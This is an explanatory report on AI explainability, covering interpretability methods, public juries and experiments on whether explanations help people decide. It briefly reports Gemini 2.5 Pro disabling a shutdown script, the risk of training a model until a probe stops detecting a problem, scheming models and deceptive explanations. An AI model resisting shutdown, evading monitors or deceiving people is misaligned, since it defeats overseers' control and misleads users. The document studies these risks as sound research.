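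Sparse autoencoders failed in the same case. Nanda and colleagues would have predicted that these would make such a pattern easier to find, but after years of research autoencoders did no better than one pair of prompts. They also did badly as a basis for probes. The team expected a probe using a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe using raw activations, but it mostly did not. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

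Autoencoders have been more useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. For example, researchers used them to find features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Altering these features could make the model invent an answer, or claim not to know something it did know.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining the network's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, but the researchers used it only to form a hypothesis, which they tested by changing the prompt.

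### The ambitious programme

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after the DeepMind announcement, Gao (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He compares the pragmatic approach to finding a fault in a program by making it print a few messages. Each message reveals only a little, and the programmer may misunderstand the program. A debugger, which shows what the program is doing at every step, can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding matters most when a model's outward behaviour cannot distinguish between two hypotheses, such as that it is honest or that it is scheming against its developers.

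Gao also wants knowledge that will outlast current models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. A commenter on his post adds that developers may be tempted to train a model until a probe no longer detects a problem, which could leave the problem in place but undetectable by the probe. Someone who understood the cause could correct it directly.

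Gao proposes some demanding tests in response to the charge that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. One is to write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the activations, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanations are good enough, the model will work as well as before. Gao says that every method currently scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. He sees this as room for improvement, but it also shows that the field is far from a complete account.

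Another commenter asks what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that a person could answer any question about the model, it seems unattainable, because the model contains more detail than a person can remember. The person could perhaps look up the details needed for each question, but to be certain of an answer, they would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes it false. The commenter doubts that an approach with weaker standards of certainty would still be ambitious.

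In practice the two sides disagree mainly about how to divide researchers' time. Nanda and colleagues want reverse-engineering to continue as one approach among several, and Gao accepts that other methods bring more immediate benefits. The pragmatic side has the better record on present models, but a good result on a chosen task doesn't rule out something important outside it.

### How language models label the parts

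A complete account of a large model would require far more labels than people could write. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 13 working years to label them all, and today's leading models have millions of neurons. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. In a separate step, a language model reads the description and a mix of new passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. The label's score is the proportion of passages the model classifies correctly. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, for both steps.

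In an older scoring method called simulation, a language model uses the feature's label to predict its activation on every word or part of a word, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. According to the research group EleutherAI, simulation can give broad labels scores that are too high. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" only in sentences about buses. The label "the word stop" would lead the model to predict activation in every sentence containing that word, yet the label could still score well.

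Detection has a similar weakness if the comparison passages are too easy. A feature that responds only to tennis could be labeled "sport" and still score highly if the other passages are about cooking and tax. Testing the label on passages about football would expose the mistake. The layout of the test can also reveal answers. If every passage were cut so that the strongest activation fell in the middle, a program could guess its position without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines such shortcuts in the data used for scoring.

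### How well the newest systems do

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to label. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread such cases and that the cat-and-car neuron, for example, detects V shapes.

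In 2023, Cammarata and others at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, has since used newer AI tools to examine 500 of these neurons, chosen at random, and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For the newer model Qwen3-32B, he treats a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activity as separate cases, and estimates that about 90% of these cases have one main job.

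The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a straightforward measure of progress because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, the two figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata himself says the result depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include, and he calls his essay a working hypothesis.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, reported a more detailed test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe what each neuron did. Using only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test.

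Their more demanding test resembles the one Gao proposes. The researchers disabled a neuron, which made the model worse, and then replaced its strongest activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage the procedure could have repaired. The focus on strong activity is a modest limitation, because removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity made the model's text prediction only 2.9% worse by the standard measure. But good descriptions of single neurons do not explain the whole network, since small errors in each could combine into a large one when all the predictions are used together.

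Language models can also translate a whole pattern of activity into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for this at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They tested AI agents on investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with these translations did better than agents without them. The translations are much easier to read than a list of features, but they need checking like any other explanation.

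### Whether a complete account needs very capable AI

Task-specific accounts do not require a generally intelligent explainer. A probe is a simple formula, and Lindsey's team used two prompts to find a useful pattern. People supplied the general intelligence beforehand by choosing the question and deciding what would count as an answer, much as the designers of sector-specific explanations do.

Labelling every part of a language model takes much broader knowledge. Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali. Another neuron responds to the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. An explainer that knew only about banking would miss both, but it might do well on a lending model, because the knowledge an explainer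 needs depends on what the network has learned.

The GPT-2 XL results suggest that more capable explainers help, since the network did not change between 2023 and 2026. But newer tools and a different way of counting also affected the result, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from more capable explainers. GPT-4o-mini can write usable labels for many features, though it cannot do most of what people mean by general intelligence. The evidence therefore supports a need for broad knowledge more strongly than a need for all-round human ability.

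A complete account might not need an intelligent explainer. ARC is looking for an algorithm that would calculate properties of a network, such as its accuracy, directly from its structure. ARC calls this work ambitious but perhaps not interpretability, because nobody would have to understand the calculation. To answer a loan applicant's question, someone would still have to select the relevant part of such an account, or of a million accurate labels.

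More capable AI could help with that selection, but proving that nothing is missing would still be a problem. In response to Cammarata's essay, Nanda objects that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups. An intelligent explainer could make good guesses about which combinations matter, but those guesses would not guarantee that the others are harmless.

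## Which explanations people ask for and accept in different settings

Few patients or loan applicants would want a label for every neuron in the model that assessed them. Researchers have asked members of the public, doctors and users of various systems what they want instead and which explanations they find good enough. An explanation is adequate in this sense if it satisfies the person who receives it. Researchers measure benefit separately, by testing whether an explanation improves people's knowledge or decisions. A patient can be satisfied with an explanation that teaches her nothing, for example.

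### What two citizens' juries chose

In February 2019, two citizens' juries, each made up of 18 members of the British public, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the systems less accurate. One jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry. Citizens' juries hear expert witnesses and discuss a policy question before voting on it. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports that the organisers selected the jurors from 451 applicants. They chose a group that roughly matched the English population in age, gender, ethnicity and education, and whose members differed in how comfortable they were with automated decisions.

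The jurors heard from four experts, one of whom argued for accuracy and another for explanations. They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use, they chose between three imaginary systems. The accuracy figures below come from the *Project explAIn Interim report* by the ICO, the regulator that helped commission the juries.

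| System | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

A full explanation let someone trace the system's reasoning from start to finish, while a partial one gave the factors that mattered but not how they mattered. The fully explained system was less accurate. It would be wrong about 25 out of 100 stroke patients, compared with five for the unexplained system.

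The jurors also rated how important it was for a person to receive an explanation. For kidney transplants, 13 of the 36 thought it at least fairly important, but only three voted for a system that would provide one. People can want an explanation and still be unwilling to give up accuracy for it. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) describes a similar gap in earlier research, in which users said they needed explanations but often accepted advice without any.

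The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the partly explained one. The overall majority for partial explanation in recruitment therefore came mostly from Coventry.

### The jurors' reasons

*Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, from the NIHR Greater Manchester Patient Safety Translational Research Centre, reports that jurors thought mainly about saving lives and not wasting kidneys in the medical scenarios. One considered an explanation inessential in "a matter of life or death". Many also doubted that patients could do much with an explanation, since they could not change the medical facts behind the decision. A group in Coventry compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. The few who voted for partial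 explanations thought these might help a patient avoid another stroke.

The jurors also leaned towards explanations in prosecution, where the stakes are high too, so high stakes alone cannot account for this pattern. They wanted offenders to be able to challenge a decision and learn what to work on, and they wanted proof that the system was not biased. Some doubted that an AI could judge anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. Others preferred the most accurate system because a mistake could affect the rest of someone's life.

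Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they did not think there was necessarily one best person for a job. They valued feedback that would help rejected applicants do better next time. The Royal Society for Arts ran separate juries, and its *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports that participants also worried about unexplained hiring decisions, while in healthcare they worried that AI would lack empathy.

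None of the four scenarios involved credit, but a loan refusal seems closer to recruitment than to medicine. The applicant can change some of the facts that counted against her and apply again, and she may suspect bias.

On the last day, the jurors considered AI decisions in general. None of them thought that AI systems should provide explanations in every context, and only one wanted an AI system to explain a kind of decision that people would not normally explain. Where people do usually give reasons, most jurors wanted the AI's explanations to resemble human ones. A narrow program may struggle to do this if it includes answering follow-up questions.

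### How far the votes can be trusted

The ICO concluded that context determines how much an explanation matters and what people will use it for. It listed seven considerations, including the urgency of the decision, the scope for bias, whether the person can change the relevant factors, and whether the data come from a scientific or social process. It inferred that no single type of explanation suits every decision and suggested listing the types, which became the six in its later guidance. It also cautioned that people who would rather not follow the reasoning behind a medical decision may still want some information, such as what safety checks the system went through.

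Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that a law entitling people to explanations of AI decisions in all circumstances might not be in their best interests. This would be true if explanations made medical systems much less accurate, but the juries could not show that they do, because the organisers invented the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice. There is no need to trade accuracy for explanations when a readable model is just as accurate.

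The framing of the questions may also have favoured accuracy. The ICO acknowledges that the questions encouraged jurors to think about the majority who would receive a correct decision. The minority with a wrong diagnosis would have the most use for an explanation. Some people from industry who discussed the results with the ICO doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined themselves in that minority.

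The witnesses also differed between scenarios. Those in the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney, while those on recruitment and criminal justice would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. With only 36 jurors, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between the medical scenarios and the other two is too large to dismiss.

The organisers did not ask the jurors what an explanation should contain or when someone should give it. The votes are therefore evidence about in which settings people want explanations, but not about which explanations they would accept.

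### What doctors want

Doctors seem to want explanations more than the jurors did. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred AI that could explain itself. But the physicians didn't have to say what they would give up for explanations, and the kidney votes show how much that can matter. Doctors also have more reason than patients to want explanations, because they may have to answer for a decision and explain it to the patient, while patients are already used to relying on someone else's judgment.

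For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) surveyed intensive care and emergency clinicians about when explanations would help them trust a model. They describe explainability as a model's ability to justify its outcomes and help clinicians rationalise its predictions. This is closer to justification than to explanation, like the evidence doctors wanted from another clinical tool. The risk is that a skilled doctor can probably find a rationale for a wrong prediction too.

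Both surveys are at least five years old, so they predate the language models that can now discuss a case with a doctor. A doctor who can ask follow-up questions may want a different kind of first explanation.

### Four ways to explain an unwelcome decision

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared explanations more directly. They wrote short stories about people who had received bad news from an automated system, such as a loan refusal or a frozen bank account, and explained each decision in one of four ways:

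- Input influence is a form of feature attribution.
- Sensitivity is a form of counterfactual explanation that covers each fact in turn.
- A case-based explanation describes a similar person from the past.
- A demographic explanation gives statistics about people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

In one story, an insurer denies a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate. The case-based explanation is that Claire, an earlier customer with a similar driving record, had an accident the following year.

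The researchers first interviewed 19 people. Some judged a decision more kindly if the explanation offered a realistic way to get a different result. One approved of telling a rejected loan applicant that another £2,000 of income would have been enough. Another complained that a statistic about how many women had had their accounts frozen "gives you nothing". Some objected to any judgement based on statistics about other people, however the system explained it.

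In an online experiment, 65 people saw all four explanation styles applied to the same person. Participants rated case-based explanations worst, thinking they reflected a less fair process and less appropriate factors, most consistently in comparison with the sensitivity style. Most of the differences between styles disappeared in a separate experiment, in which 325 people each saw only one style, or no explanation, across 12 stories.

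Binns and colleagues suggest that people who see the same style repeatedly get used to it and pay more attention to the story. People may also have firm views about which facts a lender or insurer should use, and those facts were the same in every style. A refused applicant normally receives one letter from one bank, so the larger experiment is probably closer to her situation. If so, the style of the letter may barely affect whether she thinks the refusal was fair, even though a counterfactual would give her much more to act on than a demographic statistic.

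The poor ratings don't prove that case-based explanations are bad. People disliked the idea of judging one person by what happened to another, but a model trained on past customers does work roughly like that, and sensitivity-based explanations don't show it. A bank that wanted only to seem fair would therefore have a reason to avoid explanations that make the basis of its decisions obvious. Binns and colleagues could not test whether people preferred explanations that were faithful to the model, because no real model made the decisions.

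### How much to tell people

Companies often keep explanations short. The music service Pandora, for example, explained each recommendation in a single sentence. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) asked whether simple explanations were best. They built a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. They varied how truthful each part of its explanations was (soundness) and how much of the system the explanations covered (completeness). The least sound version described a rule about a single feature, such as how loud a song was, instead of the 100 trees.

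Among the 17 participants, those whose explanations were both sound and complete understood the recommender best and mostly trusted the explanations. Those whose explanations were complete but unsound thought them well worth the effort of reading, but this group also gave the three lowest trust scores. One member could not see why the explanations kept citing loudness and ignored everything else. Simplifying an explanation in ways that make it less accurate can therefore make it less acceptable.

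However, participants could not tell exactly what was wrong. The group given complete but unsound explanations correctly rated them as unsound but also wrongly rated them as incomplete. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of a singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. Each group had only four or five people, so the comparisons between groups are suggestive at best.

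*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports contrary results from a more recent experiment on programs that choose their actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Participants who received full explanations trusted the system less than those who received none. Contrastive explanations, which covered only why the system took one action instead of another, led to more trust than full ones, and the system in this case deserved that trust. But participants did not consistently prefer them. The researchers suspect this was sometimes because participants were thinking of a different alternative from the one the explanation addressed, as Miller's work on why-questions would predict.

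These results may be compatible. In the music study, a researcher asked participants after every song why the system had chosen it, which gave them a good reason to study a long explanation. Most people who use a recommender have no such reason. A short answer to the loan applicant's question, with the option to see more, would suit both findings. But Binns and colleagues cite research on clinical software suggesting that an explanation with too little detail can reduce trust.

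### Satisfied by an empty explanation

A serious objection to using acceptance as a standard is that people may accept an explanation that tells them nothing. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let the researcher go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier. Psychologists call such empty reasons placebic.

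Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw slightly more informative ones, such as that the algorithm used her age, weight and height to calculate her calorie needs.

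| Number in each group of ten who agreed | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| They felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The app recommended a salad for lunch. Four people in each group with explanations chose it for the mother, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

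The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the fuller explanations described calculations that never took place, and people accepted those too. But the groups were tiny, all the participants had a background in IT, and little depended on the choice of lunch. Eiband and colleagues did not test whether an empty reason would satisfy people facing a high-risk decision, such as a medical one. Someone who badly needs a loan would probably read the bank's reasons more critically.

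*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 100 online participants solved chess puzzles. When someone made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. One group then read an empty ("placebic") explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A second group read a useful explanation, for example that the move would attack the king and a rook at once. A third group received no explanation. In later puzzles without help, the group given useful explanations did better than the group given empty ones. But in the final survey, the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how well they thought the program had explained its moves.

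This only partly supports the objection. Empty explanations did not make people more satisfied than no explanation, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They suspect the explanations annoyed people, because most of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. A survey with about 30 people per group could also have missed a modest difference. Still, the survey alone gave no reason to choose the explanations that taught people something.

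People do react to some bad explanations. Shymanski and colleagues cite *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy* (2019), an image classification experiment in which people thought a system less accurate if its explanations went against their expectations. But an explanation can look senseless because it accurately describes a model that makes decisions in a senseless way. The classifier that recognised posts about atheism by the word "Posting" is an example, and someone who judged its explanation by how reasonable it looked would have rejected it even though it was true.

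### Why people prefer stories

Language models can make technical explanations much more appealing. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), Martens and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn Shapley values and counterfactuals into narratives. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that general users found the narratives more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for Shapley values and 90% for counterfactuals. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that experts preferred them too. Users also understood the model's reasoning much better from narratives than from raw Shapley values.

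A narrative explanation does more than put numbers into sentences. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) sets out rules for language models that write such explanations. Each explanation should have a beginning, a middle and an end. It should also identify causes and effects, avoid reading like a list, and use varied words and active verbs.

These rules can lead the model to add claims of its own. Suppose it is given only that the loan applicant's debt ratio took 30 points off her score and her income took off 10. It might write that 40% of her income goes on debts, which would leave her little to cover an unexpected bill, so the bank doubted that she could keep up her payments. This is easy to follow and quite possibly true of such borrowers, but the bank's formula contains nothing about unexpected bills. As *How good is my story?* (2024)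 points out, nobody can check such additions against the original Shapley values. Rewriting a faithful explanation as a fluent narrative can therefore make it partly unfaithful, even though people like it better.

The effect is more worrying when an explanation is deliberately false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that such explanations can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. Marusich and colleagues found that even honest narratives made people follow an AI's predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong.

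### Consent and the right to object

People's judgments of an explanation still matter, because some explanations serve their purpose only if the recipient understands them. A patient who cannot follow the reasons for a treatment cannot give informed consent to it, however faithful the explanation is. The European right to contest automated decisions is of little use to someone whose explanation is a page of figures she does not understand. Her complaint that the explanation is inadequate should count, even if an engineer finds it clear.

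For both purposes, she needs to understand an explanation well enough to reject it or the decision. The 62-year-old man whose bank hid that it had counted his age against him might be satisfied with its explanation, but that would help the bank more than him. Data scientists the ICO consulted likewise thought that people could use an explanation to challenge a decision only if it truthfully justified the decision, rather than misrepresenting the reasons to appease them.

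A bank should therefore test its explanations against the model before asking customers whether they like them. Eiband and colleagues also recommend comparing new explanations with placebic ones, as well as with no explanation. If applicants are just as happy with a letter saying the bank refused them "because of the result of our assessment", their approval of its usual letter is no evidence that they learned anything from it.

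## Whether partial explanations improve people's decisions

Because people can be satisfied with explanations that teach them nothing, researchers also test whether explanations lead to better decisions. In a typical experiment, people judge a series of cases with advice from an AI, which they can follow or reject, and some also see an explanation of the advice. On average, the explanations improve decisions very little, but on a few tasks they have helped a great deal.

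### What the experiments measure

The simplest measure is decision accuracy, the share of cases a person gets right. Some researchers use balanced accuracy, which averages the person's accuracy on each kind of case. If 86 of 100 products are sound, an inspector who approves all of them has an accuracy of 86% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Researchers may also record how long each decision takes, since an explanation that improves accuracy slightly but doubles the time may not be worthwhile.

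Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that researchers still define and measure it in different ways.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that this definition depends on luck. Suppose a program recommends approving two loan applicants with identical files, and one repays while the other defaults. By this definition, an officer who approved both relied on the program appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people follow whichever is more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. This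 is fairer to the officer, but it requires a good estimate of how accurate the officer and the program each are.

For a yes-or-no decision with a known answer, a person can be right only by following correct advice or overriding wrong advice, so appropriate reliance equals accuracy. Reporting how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice is more informative.

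### Why explained advice needs a comparison with unexplained advice

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare explained advice with the same advice unexplained. Suppose loan officers judge 65 of 100 applications correctly on their own, 75 with a program's advice, and 76 when the advice comes with an explanation. The explanation adds one correct decision. Comparing explained advice with no advice would suggest that it adds 11, because that comparison includes the ten added by the advice itself.

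Even a gain in that comparison could come from blind trust. If the program is right 90% of the time and the officers 65%, anything that makes them agree with it more often will tend to improve their accuracy, even if it gives them no information about the case. So researchers also need to check what happens when the program is wrong.

### What 27 articles found together

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 experiments from 27 articles. In all of them, people chose between given answers. Because the tasks differed, Haag expressed the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary.

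People who received AI advice with an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, based on about 4,589 participants. At that difference, the average person with explained advice would do better than about 70% of people without help. Compared with people who received only the advice, the improvement was just 0.09 standard deviations, based on 7,706 participants, and the average person with explained advice would do better than about 54% of them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

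| Experiments included | Effect of adding an explanation to the advice |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 |
| Examples | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 |

The true benefit may be smaller still. Haag rated an experiment as more likely to be biased if, for example, its researchers excluded some people after assigning them to groups, or did not explain how they had assigned them. Experiments at high risk of bias reported larger gains from explanations, and without them the average fell to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no help, however, experiments at low risk of bias reported the larger gains.

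The differences between types of explanation were not significant, but the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are too imprecise to show that the types are equally good. The effect of counterfactuals could plausibly be anywhere between −0.26 and 0.21. Haag suggests that the type matters less than how well an explanation fits the task, so the same type could help people with one decision and distract people making another.

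When Haag removed the five most unusual results, the average hardly changed, at 0.10, but most of the variation between experiments disappeared. Explanations thus usually make little difference to accuracy, except on a few tasks.

### Agreeing more without judging better

Another meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did much better than people without it (effect size 0.64), but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.23). Explanations did not significantly change either result.

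Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which an AI was right 73% of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. People were right about 55% of the reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when an AI is wrong. If so, an explanation can't help much unless it supplies some of the knowledge a person lacks.

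Newer experiments with language models show that explanations can change people's behaviour without improving their decisions. Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw the facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three of the four groups also saw GPT-4o's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

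None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Agreeing more often with a fairly accurate AI would normally improve accuracy, but much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

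The extremely persuasive explanations were no better at getting people to agree, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. They also made people slower to decide, even though timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared. A user would therefore need more extra time than the measured delay, because they would also have to read the explanation.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a small gain in accuracy. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced, using photographs, technical details and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right about 75% of them. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details.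 Half of each group also received written explanations.

| Advice shown | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Overall verdict and two separate verdicts | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Explanations added 2.1 percentage points in the first case and 3.8 in the second. The second gain was statistically significant on its own, as was the average of the two. The gain came from people following the AI's correct verdicts more often. Explanations did not make them better at correcting its mistakes. People overrode 40.0% of its wrong verdicts without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

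That can happen without any improvement in judgement. When an AI is right 75% of the time, four extra agreements, spread evenly over its verdicts, will on average include three correct decisions and one mistake. Anyone who followed every verdict would have scored about 75%, which is better than any group did. When people overrode the AI, they were wrong more than twice as often as they were right.

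The separate verdicts had a similar effect. People followed the AI more when its verdict from the photographs matched its verdict from the details, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate accuracy. When the verdicts differed, people made little use of the warning. Showing more of how a system reached its answer can therefore make the answer more persuasive without revealing its errors.

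### Tasks on which explanations helped

In other experiments, explanations did help people correct the AI. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two kinds of reasoning in university students. The first was visual puzzles in which a person chooses the missing panel in a pattern. When 27 students saw an AI's answers, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding explanations made them more confident but did not improve their accuracy further. A second experiment with 100 students also found no significant benefit from adding explanations.

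The second kind was logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI answered six of the ten questions correctly. Students who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, which was better than the AI. Students who saw explanations followed its correct answers more often and corrected nearly half of its wrong ones, compared with about a quarter without explanations.

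One reason may be that the task and the explanation were both in words. An LSAT question also contains the whole argument the student has to assess, so a careful reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. But explanations written by experts brought accuracy to only 55.5%, so a verbal task does not guarantee a large gain. Each group had only 20 students, and the puzzles and logic questions used different AI models. A larger experiment would be needed to establish which of these differences mattered.

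*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence involving people at their own jobs. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for faults. They all saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the AI suspected a fault.

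The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, slightly better than the AI alone. Workers with heatmaps found 93% of the faulty boards, compared with 82% for the others, and both groups took about five seconds per image. The heatmap helped because it showed workers where to check. A worker who sees a red patch can compare it with the same place on the faultless board and notice that a component is missing. If nothing is wrong there, she has a good reason to overrule the AI.

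In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, again without slowing them down. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms but found no more lesions. Unlike the factory workers, they overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions when they had heatmaps. A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but she still has to judge whether a faint shadow is a lesion. She may find it harder to disagree with the AI once the shadow is highlighted.

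The following table separates the two parts of appropriate reliance. For the logic questions, people corrected the AI only if they also chose the right answer.

| Task | Followed correct advice, without and with explanation | Corrected wrong advice, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |
| Chest X-rays (Senoner and colleagues) | 72.4%, 82.1% | 57.7%, 50.8% |
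| Circuit boards (Senoner and colleagues) | 93.5%, 98.6% | 86.4%, 96.9% |
| Logic questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 62.5%, 89.2% | 27.5%, 47.5% |

Explanations made people more willing to follow accurate advice on all four tasks, but helped them correct mistakes on only two. Professional expertise does not account for the difference, since the radiologists were experts and the students were not. When Senoner and colleagues gave the factory task to people recruited online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the 7.7 points the factory workers gained. The picture of a faultless board probably gave the online recruits most of the knowledge they needed.

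### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok accounts for such differences by arguing that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check the answer. Suppose a person asks an AI whether a maze has a way out. If the answer is only "yes", she has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than finding a path herself.

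Checking an explanation can sometimes confirm that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. If an AI says a maze has a way out and draws a path that runs through a wall, its reasoning is bad, but the maze may still have a way out. A small change to the question can also make the same kind of explanation useless for checking the answer. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them does not show that the other two are further away.

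Many common explanations describe what influenced an AI without showing whether its answer is right. Suppose a program decides that a film review is positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. That sentence is a sensible reason, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. An explanation can also give a poor reason for a correct answer, so the reader may reject the answer or have to solve the problem themselves.

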